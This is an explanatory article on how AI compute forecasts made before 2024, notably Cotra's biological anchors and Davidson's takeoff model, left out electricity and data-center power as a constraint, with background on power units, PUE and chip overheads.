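# Electricity and data-center power as a constraint missing from AI forecasts made before 2024

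## The basics of data-center power and compute forecasts

Companies train and run large AI models in data centers, buildings that supply thousands of specialized chips with electricity, network links and cooling. Since about 2020, several researchers have tried to predict when AI will match human professionals by projecting how much computing developers will be able to buy. They multiplied the money developers might spend by the computing a dollar buys, then adjusted for better software, but did not include a term for electricity. Two influential forecasts of this type are Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report of 2020 and Tom Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speeds for the foundation Open Philanthropy.

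In August 2024, Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI computing, published *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, a study of what might stop the growth of AI training before the end of the decade. It concluded that power was the constraint "likely to bind first", ahead of chip manufacturing capacity. About a year after Davidson's report, the leading candidate for what would slow AI down was therefore an input that the best-known forecasts had left out. That omission is serious unless money can always buy more power in time.

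### What a compute forecast is for

Researchers use "compute" to mean the amount of calculation that goes into an AI system. They count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. They measure the size of a training run in total FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. Recent frontier training runs, which produce the most capable models of their time, take about 10^26 FLOP. If everyone on Earth did one such operation every second, they would need about 400 million years to do that many (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*).

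Forecasters track compute because it is measurable and because AI models have improved fairly steadily as developers trained them with more of it. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. Cotra estimated how many FLOP it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, and how quickly the FLOP available to developers were growing. The forecast date is the year when the supply reaches the requirement. When Cotra wrote, the most advanced model, GPT-3, had taken about 10^23 FLOP to train, and the estimated requirement was many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) higher.

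Better training software gets more out of each operation, so forecasters work with effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the quality of the software that uses it. In Davidson's illustration, one FLOP used with 2025 software might do as much as ten used with 2020 software. Only physical compute draws power, so a better algorithm raises effective compute without new chips or substations. Effective compute would therefore still grow somewhat even under a hard limit on power.

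Forecasts of this kind estimate both dates, usually called timelines, and the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating a modest share of cognitive work to automating nearly all of it. In Davidson's Open Philanthropy report, takeoff starts with AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends at 100%. Its length depends on how much more effective compute is needed to train the more capable AI, and on how fast effective compute in the largest training run grows each year. Davidson's best guess is that the more capable AI needs 10,000 times as much, with anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible. In a simple version without any help from AI, effective compute grows by an average of half an order of magnitude a year, and takeoff lasts about eight years. In the full simulation, where AI takes over part of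 the research and speeds up the economy, the median is about three years.

The simple version already includes one physical limit. Growth starts at about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year and falls to about 0.4 once developers can no longer raise the share of the world's AI chips that they devote to a single run. A limit on power would work in much the same way, by slowing growth so that a given increase takes longer.

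These forecasts depend heavily on how fast compute is assumed to grow. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 blog retrospective, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but estimates from later data put the growth at 10.7-fold. A 10,000-fold increase takes a little over seven years at a constant 3.6-fold a year and just under four at 10.7-fold. When the analyst John Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's model, the forecast date for AI able to do essentially all cognitive work moved from 2043 to 2030. Most of the discrepancy lay in software, which improved much faster than either Cotra or Davidson had assumed. The forecasts were too slow, whereas leaving out a real limit on power would make a forecast too fast.

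### Power, energy and capacity

Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity, and energy is the amount it uses over time. A device that draws one kilowatt for one hour uses one kilowatt-hour. Data-center power is usually measured in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts, and energy in terawatt-hours (TWh), or trillions of watt-hours. A constant load of 1 GW would use 8.76 TWh in a year.

Discussions of AI use units of both energy and power, often without converting between them. National statistics tend to count energy. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, estimate that American data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. Spread evenly over the year, that is about 22 GW. Anyone planning a power line or a transformer needs to know the highest load of the year rather than the average, because the equipment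 has to carry it.

Capacity is the most power that a plant can produce or a site can take, while draw is the power the site takes at a given moment. Data centers seldom draw their full capacity because servers sit idle between jobs, operators shut equipment down for maintenance, and designers add spare circuits in case one fails. Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centers draw 60% to 80% of their capacity on average.

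A server's power use also depends on the kind of work it does. Smith and colleagues assume that servers used for training run at 80% of their maximum computing intensity on average. For servers that answer users' requests, they assume only 20% by 2030, because companies have to install enough of them for the busiest hours. In their central case, an idle AI server still draws about 20% of its rated power. Some industry experts told them this figure could reach 50% where operators keep machines ready to respond quickly. Nobody has published enough measurements to settle the question.

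Confusing capacity with draw can double or halve a number. In their central projection, Smith and colleagues estimate that American data centers will use 649 TWh in 2030, an average draw of 74 GW. They also estimate that data centers use only about half of the grid connection they request, because developers ask for a margin above what the equipment needs. On that basis, the projected use would require 148 GW of connections, and a headline could correctly give either figure.

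Capacity usually matters most for the growth of computing, because a developer cannot safely install more chips than the site can supply with power when all of them are running at high load, even if average power use over the year is low.

### From the substation to the chip

A data center gets its electricity from the grid, on-site generators, or both. A substation beside the buildings lowers the voltage, and diesel generators usually provide backup if the main supply fails. Inside, distribution equipment carries the power to racks, which are cabinets a little over two meters tall that hold the servers. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, one of Nvidia's standard racks holds 72 AI chips and uses more than 100 kilowatts, around ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center.

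Nearly all of that power turns into heat. Fans can't remove it quickly enough, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates mounted on the chips and transfers the heat to a separate loop of water. Chillers or cooling towers outside the building then release the heat into the air. The cooling equipment also uses electricity, and it uses more on hot afternoons.

A data center has two power ratings. IT power is the electrical capacity available to servers, storage and network equipment. Facility power is the capacity of the whole site, including cooling, lighting and losses in electrical equipment. The ratio of facility power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness, or PUE. A site with 100 megawatts (MW) of IT power and a PUE of 1.4 needs a supply of 140 MW.

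Published PUE figures are often lower than that, mainly because they are averages over a year. Google averaged 1.09 across its data centers in 2025. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of AI data centers uses a default of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, including Google, and 1.4 for everyone else. These defaults are peak values, which compare the two capacities. The substation has to handle the peak, while the yearly average is the right ratio for calculating an electricity bill.

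Even IT power overstates what the AI chips receive. Epoch AI broke down the peak demand of a data center built around Nvidia's GB200 systems. A server needs 1.53 times the power of its AI chips, because it also holds ordinary processors, memory and internal links. Switches and management computers multiply that by 1.14, and cooling and losses multiply it by another 1.4, so the whole site needs 2.44 times the power of its AI chips. Of every 100 watts that enter the site, about 71 reach the computing equipment, 63 reach the servers and 41 reach the AI chips.

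The 41% figure is an estimate for one type of hardware at peak load, drawn largely from design documents, and it depends on the assumptions. Replacing the PUE of 1.4 with the 1.2 of a large cloud company raises the share to 48%. Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume* gives a range of 50% to 60% for very large data centers, based on energy used rather than peak capacity. About half is a safe summary. Leaving out the overhead is a much bigger error than choosing the wrong value for it. Using an overhead of 2.5, Epoch AI calculated that all the AI chips sold by the major manufacturers as of 2025 would need about 30 GW, while the ratings of the chips alone add up to only about 12 GW.

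### Four anchors of scale

Quantities in this subject range from under a kilowatt to more than a thousand gigawatts. Four reference points cover that range, though they do not all measure the same thing.

| | Power | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| One Nvidia H100 chip | 1.7 kilowatts | Peak facility power, with all overhead; the chip alone has a rating of 0.7 kilowatts |
| The cluster that trained Llama 3.1 405B | 27 MW | Peak facility power for 16,000 H100 chips |
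| The Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | IT power in November 2026 |
| All large US power plants | 1,281 GW | Generating capacity at the end of 2025 |

The H100 was the leading AI chip in 2024, when Epoch AI made the estimates for the chip and the cluster. Analysts still commonly express a mixed stock of chips in H100 equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing speed. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a frontier model, that same year. The training cluster's 27 MW equals the average consumption of about 23,000 American households. Training lasted 72 days, so the cluster used at most about 47 gigawatt-hours, or 0.047 TWh, for the final run.

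New Carlisle, the largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), is nearly forty times larger, at about a gigawatt. The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The campus figure is an estimate, and estimates of this kind fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. With a peak PUE of 1.2, the whole site would need roughly 1.24 GW. The increase from 27 MW to a gigawatt does not measure the growth of training runs, because an operator can divide a campus among many jobs and customers.

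American power plants generated 4,429 TWh in 2025, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States*. That is an average of about 506 GW, or about 40% of what the plants could have produced by running at full capacity all year. The other 775 GW was not all spare capacity, because some plants exist to meet demand on the hottest afternoons and run less than 15% of the time, and wind and solar plants produce only when the weather allows.

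A steady load of 1 GW is about 0.2% of that average output, but it is very large for a single location. Aluminum smelters, which are among the factories that use the most electricity, reach about 1 GW and seldom go much beyond it. The largest power plant in the United States, the Grand Coulee dam, has a capacity of 6.8 GW.

### What it means for a constraint to bind

A binding constraint is the input whose shortage limits output, so adding more of any other input would help little. Suppose a data center has 100 MW of facility power and each H100 uses 1.7 kilowatts of it. The site can run about 58,800 H100s. If the owner has only 50,000, chips are the binding constraint, and a bigger substation would add no computing. If another 30,000 arrive, power becomes the binding constraint, because the site cannot run about 21,000 of the 80,000 chips. Buying more chips would then add no computing until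 the power supply grows. At 136 MW, all 80,000 can run, and chips are the binding constraint again.

In practice, a data-center owner short of power can get somewhat more computing from the same supply by replacing old chips with more efficient ones or running existing chips more slowly. A shortage that limits computing this year may also be over in three years if someone has ordered the equipment to end it.

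Epoch AI compared four possible limits on the largest training run of 2030: power, chip manufacturing, training data, and the unavoidable delays in passing signals through larger systems. It found that power was likely to be the first to constrain training, but that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 5,000 times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, would probably be feasible by 2030.

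## How forecasts made before 2024 projected compute

Cotra and Davidson both treated compute as something a developer buys, so money is the main limit in both models. The models' physical limits mostly concern chips.

### Cotra's requirement and supply

Cotra circulated her report as a draft in 2020. In the post announcing it, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned readers that her estimates were still changing and that she had not settled many of the inputs. In the report, she tried to estimate the year in which a developer could afford to train a transformative model, meaning a single AI model that, once people ran many copies of it, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

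Cotra estimated how much compute such a model requires by asking how much computing had gone into producing a human brain, which she took as proof that general intelligence is possible. She found no single way to count that, so she used six "biological anchors", which Epoch AI summarized in 2022. The smallest, with a median of about 10^28 FLOP, is based on the computing a brain does between birth and the age of 32. The largest, about 10^41, includes the activity of every nervous system since the first neurons evolved. Three more anchors assume a neural network about as powerful as the brain. They differ in how much data it takes to tell whether a change to the network has helped, and their medians are 10^32, 3 × 10^34 and 10^37. The sixth is based on the size of the human genome and has a median of 10^33. Cotra gave the three neural-network anchors a combined 65% of the weight and the other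 three 25%. She kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six were too low.

All of those amounts assume the algorithms of 2020. On the supply side, Cotra multiplied three factors:

compute available in a given year = FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the largest run × software progress since 2020

Heim (2021) explained in *Transformative AI and Compute* that each factor follows a logistic curve, growing by a steady percentage at first and then flattening as it approaches a ceiling. The table gives Cotra's own inputs from 2020 alongside a group of forecasters' median answers from 2022, which sometimes appear in copies of her spreadsheet.

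| Input | Cotra, 2020 | Forecasters, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 4 × 10^17 | 7 × 10^17 (for 2024) |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Ceiling on FLOP per dollar | 10^24 | no forecast |
| Cost of the largest run in 2025 | $1 billion | $35 million (for 2024) |
| Time for spending on the largest run to double | about 2 years until 2040, then longer | 8.4 years |
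| Cap on spending for one run | 1% of the largest economy's GDP | no forecast |
| Growth of that economy | 3% a year | no forecast |
| Time for better software to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor | 1.6 years |

Some later comparisons list the doubling time of spending as 2.5 years, but Cotra's figure was two. She derived it from a budget of $1 billion in 2025 and $100 billion in 2040, which is a doubling every 2.3 years, and rounded down. Her published spreadsheet also contains placeholders, such as equal weights for the six anchors. Astral Codex Ten's 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*, pointed out that the sheet does not reproduce her results until the user enters her weights.

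With these inputs, the largest run of 2025 comes to 4 × 10^17 × 10^9, or 4 × 10^26 FLOP. By 2040 the price has halved six times, so a dollar buys 64 times as much compute, and the developer spends 100 times as many dollars. The largest run then reaches about 2.6 × 10^30 FLOP. If better software has halved the compute required every two to three years since 2020, that run is equivalent to one 100 to 1,000 times larger with 2020 software, or about 3 × 10^32 to 3 × 10^33 FLOP. That is more than the smallest of the three neural-network anchors and roughly 10 to 100 times less than the middle one.

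Cotra's full calculation did this for every year and every anchor. It gave a probability of about 8% that the compute for a transformative model would be affordable by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The probability passed 50% in 2052, and Cotra rounded her median to 2050. In August 2022 she revised it to 2040.

### Where the prices and budgets came from

The starting price was about $1 an hour, the cost of renting a V100, an Nvidia data-center chip from 2018. In 2020 that dollar bought about 10^17 operations, or about 28 trillion a second over the hour. Cotra assumed that a training run would use about a third of a chip's rated speed.

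Her halving time of 2.5 years was a compromise. Prices had recently taken three to four years to halve, but over a longer period they had fallen faster, and she expected new chips to bring back some of that speed. Heim lists the improvements that Cotra thought could make compute about 144 times cheaper in roughly 20 years:

- more efficient transistors, a factor of 3
- chips designed for AI, with lower numerical precision and faster links, a factor of 6
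- chipmakers spreading research costs over longer periods as progress slows, a factor of 2
- buyers spreading the purchase price over longer periods for the same reason, a factor of 2
- economies of scale and further specialization, which would make chips cheaper relative to the power they consume, a factor of 2

A 144-fold gain in 20 years is a doubling every 2.8 years, close to the rate Cotra used. Her ceiling of 10^24 FLOP per dollar allows about six orders of magnitude of further progress, half as many as the industry had achieved since the 1960s. If FLOP per dollar kept doubling every 2.5 years, it would reach the ceiling in the late 2070s. Cotra said she would bet on some new technology, such as optical computing, eventually exceeding it.

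Cotra considered her price forecasts the most likely in her report "to be knowably mistaken", according to remarks Hadshar collected in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. She had not read the semiconductor industry's technical forecasts or interviewed any hardware experts, and she thought the projection was reasonably solid only until about 2040.

The starting price turned out to be wrong by almost a factor of ten. In 2022 Cotra raised the 2025 figure from 4 × 10^17 to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, for three reasons. The V100's successor, the A100, did two to three times as much computation per dollar. Large companies paid two to three times less than the public rental price. Developers had also learned to use about half of a chip's rated speed instead of a third. But she also thought it less likely than before that anyone would spend $1 billion on a single training run by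 2025. The two corrections have opposite effects on projected compute, which helps explain why her original projection of 4 × 10^26 FLOP for such a run is within a factor of about four of recent frontier runs.

Those three reasons would affect a data center very differently. A discount lets the developer buy more chips, each of which needs as much power as before. A better chip may do more work with the same power. Cotra's equation uses only operations per dollar, so a discount and an equally large improvement in the chip have the same effect in it.

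Cotra based her budget figures on company finances. She estimated that the most expensive training run in 2020 cost a few million dollars. Spending would have to double about every six months to reach $1 billion by 2025, which she thought was consistent with recent growth and with what companies such as Google could afford. For 2040, she considered how much a company could raise if it believed it could train a transformative model. Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of 2019, and a company worth about $1 trillion might also borrow 10% to 50% of its value, or $100 billion to $500 billion. A company might therefore put hundreds of billions of dollars into such a project by 2040. Cotra expected the project's total cost to be two to ten times that of the final run, because it would also have to cover salaries, data and smaller experiments. That left about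 $100 billion for the final run's compute.

For the years after that, Cotra used large government programs as a guide. The Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of one year's American GDP over five years, or 0.3% per year. The Apollo program cost about 3.6% over its four peak years, or 0.9% per year. She capped spending on a single training run at 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

This careful argument covers what a company could pay, but not whether suppliers could make, house and power $100 billion worth of chips for one training run, or by when. Cotra's model accounts for supply only through the price of compute. If FLOP per dollar does not depend on how much the buyer spends, a developer with a hundred times the money gets a hundred times the compute in the same year.

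### How much depends on the supply inputs

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks with 169 participants, including 80 superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests. Some questions resembled the inputs to Cotra's model, and about 31 superforecasters answered each of them. Hadshar put their median answers into the model and left Cotra's compute requirement unchanged. The probability that the necessary compute would be affordable by 2050 fell from 46% to 20%, and the median date moved from 2050 to about 2090. The largest part of the difference came from slower growth in spending, which doubled every 8.4 years instead of about every two.

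The rerun is weak evidence of what those forecasters believed, since most of them would probably have rejected Cotra's framework. Their own forecasts were also poor. They expected the most expensive training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, but a run had already cost more than that by 2023. The comparison does show that slower growth in compute can by itself delay the result by decades if the compute requirement is as high as Cotra thought. If the requirement is low, developers reach it soon regardless of spending or prices, so a limit on supply makes little difference.

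Lowering the cap on spending seems to matter less. Astral Codex Ten's review lowered it to 0.1% of GDP, a tenth of Cotra's cap. The review also assumed slower economic growth, slower price declines, faster software progress and different weights on the anchors. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, but some of those changes offset one another, so the test does not isolate the cap's effect.

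Cotra gave much more attention to compute requirements than to supply. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that her requirement spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, while she spent relatively little time on prices, software and budgets. She used single values for most of the supply inputs. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher quoted by Astral Codex Ten, argued that this made the model overconfident, and that price and software progress should have been probability distributions that change over time. Distributions would have allowed for growth much slower or faster than the trend, but Cotra would still have needed a reason to expect either.

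### Davidson's Full Takeoff Model

Davidson kept Cotra's estimates of the requirement and rebuilt the supply side. The central equation in Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, is close to hers:

effective compute in the largest run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on that run

Because the factors multiply, their growth rates add:

growth of effective compute = growth of software + growth of FLOP per dollar + growth of dollars spent

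The sum is exact if each rate is in orders of magnitude a year. In Cotra's inputs for 2025 to 2040, for example, a price that halves every 2.5 years contributes 0.12 orders of magnitude a year. Spending that rises a hundredfold in 15 years contributes 0.13, and software that halves the requirement every two to three years contributes 0.10 to 0.15. The total is 0.35 to 0.40, or growth of about 2.3-fold to 2.5-fold a year.

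In the simple version of Davidson's model, growth starts at fivefold a year (0.7 orders of magnitude) and later slows to 2.5-fold (0.4). Cotra's rate after 2025 is about the same as Davidson's slower rate. Astral Codex Ten attributes 3.6-fold growth (0.56 orders of magnitude) to both forecasters, which is between Davidson's two rates and faster than Cotra's inputs imply after 2025.

The drop from 0.7 to 0.4 comes from a further step in which Davidson splits the last factor in two:

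dollars spent on the largest run = dollars spent on AI compute worldwide × share of that compute in the largest run

A developer can quickly raise the share of the world's AI chips it uses in one run while that share is small, but the share cannot exceed 100%. In the simple version, developers take eight years to cross the gap of four orders of magnitude between the start and the end of takeoff. If the slowdown came all at once, those figures would imply that the fast phase lasts about 2.7 of the eight years, during which the share grows roughly sixfold and developers cross almost half of the gap.

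The fastest takeoffs in Davidson's results, which last less than a year, mostly occur when the gap is small and the largest training run still uses only a small share of the world's chips. A developer can then cross most of the gap by moving existing chips into one run. A shortage of electricity would affect this route least, because those chips already have a power supply, but the developer would still have to connect them well enough to train one model.

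Davidson described the simple version as the takeoff that would happen if people used their AI systems only for demonstrations. The Full Takeoff Model adds the rest of the economy in stages. It first models human investment in more detail, using a standard type of growth model in which research spending improves hardware and software but each improvement takes more research than the last. This change and some other bottlenecks lengthen the best-guess takeoff from eight years to about 12.

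As effective compute grows, AI takes over more tasks in software research, hardware research and the wider economy. Davidson uses a constant-elasticity-of-substitution model, in which the tasks that AI cannot yet do limit the output of the rest. Automation still speeds up research and raises GDP, and a larger GDP pays for larger training runs. This feedback shortens the takeoff from 12 years to five, a larger effect than that of any single assumption about prices.

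To account for uncertainty in the last stage, Epoch AI coded the model and ran it 10,000 times with different inputs. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes this work. The median takeoff fell to about four years because the runs excluded combinations of a very large gap and a low requirement for the final AI, which are incompatible. Excluding them lowered the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude. Allowing for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy shortened the median takeoff to about three years.

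The model's median was 2.9 years, with a 10th percentile of 0.8 years and a 90th percentile of 12.5. Davidson then used his judgment to adjust these figures for what the model left out, including delays in training and deploying advanced AI. He kept the median at about three years, raised the 90th percentile to 20, and lowered the 10th to 0.3 to account for possible sudden jumps in capability.

Davidson's median forecast is 2043, ten years earlier than the same calculation gives with Cotra's model. Davidson gave three reasons for the difference: a higher maximum budget for the largest run, AI's help with research, and the possibility of reaching full automation sooner by running AI on enormous amounts of compute. All three assume large quantities of working chips, either in the training run itself or in the data centers that run the finished AI.

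### The limits that the models contained

Forecasts before Cotra's also usually capped spending at a share of national income. In 2018, Ryan Carey extrapolated the rapid growth in spending on the largest AI training runs and asked when it would have to stop. Carey assumed that no one would spend more than 1% of American GDP and, by Heim's account, concluded that the trend could last another 3.5 to 10 years. In 2020, Neil Thompson and colleagues found that the compute needed for deep learning was growing faster than hardware was improving. They called the trend "economically, technically and environmentally unsustainable". Their technical concern was hardware performance, and they did not estimate when a specific physical input would run out.

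Under Cotra's central assumptions, even the financial cap does not limit companies' spending until around 2044. That date assumes that the cap, 1% of American GDP, grows by 3% a year from about $210 billion in 2020, and that spending doubles every two years from $100 billion in 2040. Total software improvement is also capped, at one to five orders of magnitude depending on the anchor, but this limits how useful each operation is, not the number of operations.

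Davidson's model comes closer to including a physical limit, since the largest training run cannot use more than the world's stock of AI chips. Growth continues after the largest run reaches that limit, because worldwide spending keeps expanding the stock, and better chips and software add to the growth. In the model, an equipment shortage that held back the whole stock would have to act through worldwide spending.

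In Davidson's framework, chips also matter after training, because AI can automate a task only if there are enough chips to run copies for all the people who do it. Davidson estimated the price of this from the A100, which rented for about $1 an hour and did roughly 10^14 operations a second. The human brain may do about 10^15, so ten of these chips, at $10 an hour, would match it. In a footnote in the first part of the full text, *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson added that if AI systems were adding trillions of dollars to the economy, demand for chips could push their price back up, depending on how quickly manufacturers could expand production. Davidson concluded that chip supply would be "the key bottleneck of how many AIs we run" but had not analyzed the size of the effect.

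The footnote describes when a fixed forecast of FLOP per dollar fails. Once buyers want more chips than manufacturers can deliver, spending more mainly raises the price. The same would be true of any other input whose supply cannot grow quickly, including electrical transformers and power plants. Davidson saw the problem for chips, where it was easy to see because a small number of factories make them.

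Another physical limit in Davidson's model applies to the economy as a whole. Some tasks need buildings, machines and materials that cognitive work cannot replace. If physical capital and technology stayed fixed while cognitive work grew without limit, GDP would rise only about fourfold. Power plants are physical capital, so the model arguably includes them in a general way, but this limit acts on GDP, which affects compute through the money available for training. Having less money to buy chips is a different constraint from lacking the grid connection to run chips already bought.

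Both forecasters also left out the length of the training run, as Astral Codex Ten noted in its retrospective. A developer can get twice as many operations from the same chips by running them for twice as long. If the length is fixed, a run ten times larger needs ten times the computing speed, and the developer cannot make up for a shortage of chips or power by training longer. One participant in the 2022 tournament came close to this issue by suggesting, according to Hadshar, that experiments longer than a few months were unwise and that the size of data centers might therefore limit spending on one run.

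Cotra's equation accounts for electricity through the price of compute. Heim lists energy, hardware and possibly engineering time among the costs behind that price. Cotra started from a cloud provider's rental rate, which has to cover the provider's electricity bill. If electricity became more expensive, FLOP per dollar would fall a little and the forecast date would be slightly later. Another tournament participant wrote that electricity, use of the data center and scientists' salaries were the largest costs, ahead of hardware. This participant was still considering the price of electricity, and expected falling energy prices to make compute cheaper again. Forecasters cannot work out from a price per operation how many megawatts a site can get, or in which year.

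## Why electricity was left out, and who included it

Forecasters before 2024 left electricity out in three ways. Some never considered how much of it developers could get. Others considered it but set it aside because electricity made up a small part of the cost of computing. A few treated energy as a limit, but only on how efficient chips could become. At least one writer, however, argued that the world's power supply would slow a fast takeoff. Energy researchers were also publishing forecasts of how much electricity data centers would use.

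### Never considered

Cotra and Davidson left power out of their equations, but that is only weak evidence that they never considered it.

A clearer case is Veedrac, a pseudonymous writer whose exchanges with readers appear in *All of Veedrac's Comments + Replies*. In a 2021 post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI forecasters, Veedrac discussed transistors, memory and the links between chips, and argued that computing hardware still had a lot of room to improve. Veedrac estimated that $10 billion would buy about 100,000 processors, each the size of a whole silicon wafer, and that a modern chip factory could make them in about half a month. The post covered how to remove heat from these machines but not where their power would come from. In an end note, Veedrac listed energy efficiency as one of two things the post should have addressed.

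Electricity was easy to overlook in 2021 because training runs were still small. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 10,000 V100 chips and used 405 chip-years of computing, or about 15 days if every chip ran throughout, according to Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*. The run consumed 1,287 megawatt-hours, a figure de Vries (2023) cites in *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence*. Over 15 days, that is an average of about 3.6 MW. Microsoft, which supplied the data center, used more than 8,000 times as much electricity that year.

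The grid also gave little cause for concern. American power plants generated about as much electricity in 2021 as in 2007, so few people had recent experience of demand exceeding supply. But these facts were not a good guide to the training runs Cotra projected, such as a $100 billion run in 2040 that would cost more than 10,000 times as much as the most expensive run of 2020.

### Considered and dismissed

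In the appendix to *Transformative AI and Compute*, Heim noted that most estimates of compute prices ignored running costs, and wrote that for energy, at least, "I think this is fair". His calculation used a server with eight A100 chips, which draws about 6.5 kilowatts. At 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, a year of electricity costs about $6,800, compared with a purchase price of $200,000 to $300,000. Five years of electricity would cost 11% to 17% of the purchase price.

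Two years later, in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) got a similar result for the H100, which sold for $30,000 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. They counted only the chip's own 700 watts. At the full 1.7 kilowatts of facility power, the bill would be about $7,400, but a fair comparison would then also include the cost of the rest of the server and the building.

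Electricity makes up a larger share of the cost of cheaper hardware. One commenter on Veedrac's post estimated that power and cooling were about a quarter of the daily cost of mining cryptocurrency on a new gaming card, and about half on an older one. Heim thought electricity's share might also rise for AI chips if progress slowed and their price fell, and he recommended that forecasters keep monitoring energy costs.

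These were reasonable estimates of cost. If electricity is a tenth of the total, doubling its price makes computing only 10% more expensive, and a developer with enough money will pay. But that doesn't mean a utility can deliver twice as much power in the year the developer wants it. A forecaster who concludes from the low cost that electricity won't be a constraint is also assuming that utilities can add supply as fast as developers will pay for it.

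Veedrac made that assumption explicit in the comments. Daniel Kokotajlo, who was also working on AI forecasts, asked about energy costs. He thought it plausible that in ten years or so hardware would make up less than 10% of the cost of training giant models, with most of the rest going to electricity, upkeep and rent. Veedrac replied that energy was already a significant cost but would not become that dominant within the decade. Veedrac was less sure about the longer run, but noted that operators could save energy by running chips more slowly, new designs might use less, and solar or fusion power might become cheaper. Even if energy became the largest cost, Veedrac argued, developers could increase the supply "pretty much arbitrarily" by spending more.

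Veedrac said that the 100,000 wafer-sized processors would need only about as much power as the largest solar installations of the time produced. A project that large could also build its own power plant. Kokotajlo deferred to Veedrac's judgment and gave up what he called one of his hopes for a lower limit on the price of compute.

The largest solar installations in 2021 had a capacity of about 2 GW, roughly twice the IT power of the largest AI campus in November 2026. They reach that output only in strong sunlight, so a computer running day and night would need solar capacity several times its own power use, plus storage or another source. Veedrac gave no date for such a project either. A rich developer can probably buy almost any amount of power over 15 years. But a fast takeoff allows only two or three years, and the claim that power can be bought that quickly needs evidence about how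 fast people build power plants and grid connections. Neither Veedrac nor Kokotajlo discussed any. Veedrac suggested revisiting the matter periodically and, in reply to another commenter, accepted that energy production might eventually limit computing.

### Considered only as a limit on chip efficiency

Ho and colleagues took energy more seriously than most. They estimated how many operations per joule a chip could ever perform if it used CMOS, the technology in nearly all of today's processors. An operation uses energy in two main ways, by switching transistors and by charging the wires between them:

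energy per operation = energy per switch × number of switches + energy to charge the wires

The wire term increases with the length and number of the wires and with the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage from about 0.7 volts to 0.1, the most optimistic value they allowed, would cut it by a factor of almost 50. They gave each quantity a range, such as 30 to 3,000 transistor switches per operation, and drew values at random to get a distribution for the total. Their central estimate was that chips could become about 200 times more efficient than the H100. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, so a gain of 40 to 1,000 times is plausible.

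The paper concludes from this that energy prices set a minimum price for compute, because a buyer still has to pay for electricity however cheap chips become. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its central estimate allows about 10^22 FLOP per dollar at the precision used for the H100, a hundredth of Cotra's ceiling. Her price trend does not reach that level until after 2060, so using the lower ceiling would hardly have changed her median date.

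Ho and colleagues thanked both Heim and Davidson for discussions, so people who worked on these forecasts were familiar with the idea that energy might limit AI. But a floor under the price doesn't show how much power a developer can get.

### World power supply as a limit on takeoff

The main exception is Jacob Cannell, who argued in a 2022 LessWrong essay that the human brain is already close to the physical limits of energy efficiency. A millionfold improvement over the brain's efficiency might let AI make two decades of normal hardware progress in a short burst. If Cannell is right, most of that improvement is impossible, and further growth has to come from more chips and more power.

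In the comments, Cannell applied this to takeoff, arguing that the world's power supply could not support much more artificial computing than all living human brains already perform. That made energy "a primary limiter on a fast takeoff with GPUs", the type of chip that most AI developers use. Cannell put world power output at under 5,000 GW. In one of Cannell's examples, 1,000 chips run 1,000 brain-sized AI agents on a megawatt. At one kilowatt per agent, the entire supply would run at most 5 billion agents. In another example, from a related discussion, each agent needs 20 kilowatts, so the maximum is 250 million.

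Kokotajlo objected that energy was less than 10% of the cost of compute. By Cannell's own figures, power and cooling for one agent would cost about $2,000 a year, which Kokotajlo said "is nothing" for a machine able to do a person's work. He accepted that energy was a constraint, but only in the sense that cheese is one, since an AI that consumed enormous amounts of cheese would also be impractical. He thought the constraint mattered only if it was "taut", or binding.

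Cannell agreed that energy probably was not a tight constraint on the first human-level systems, at least in terms of cost, but added that power production and chip manufacturing are hard to expand quickly. A later comment, reproduced in *Pandemic Prediction Checklist*, treated this as an admission that neither energy nor any other resource was a bottleneck. That reading goes too far, because Kokotajlo had shown that one agent would be cheap to run, while Cannell's claim was about how many agents the world could run and how soon.

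Cannell's limit was distant, though. A developer can fail to get enough electricity for one site long before AI uses all the world's electricity. Cannell also thought chip production was by far the tighter limit at the time.

### What energy researchers were forecasting

Energy researchers studied how much electricity computing would use and how that would affect the climate, but they seldom asked whether a shortage of power would limit computing.

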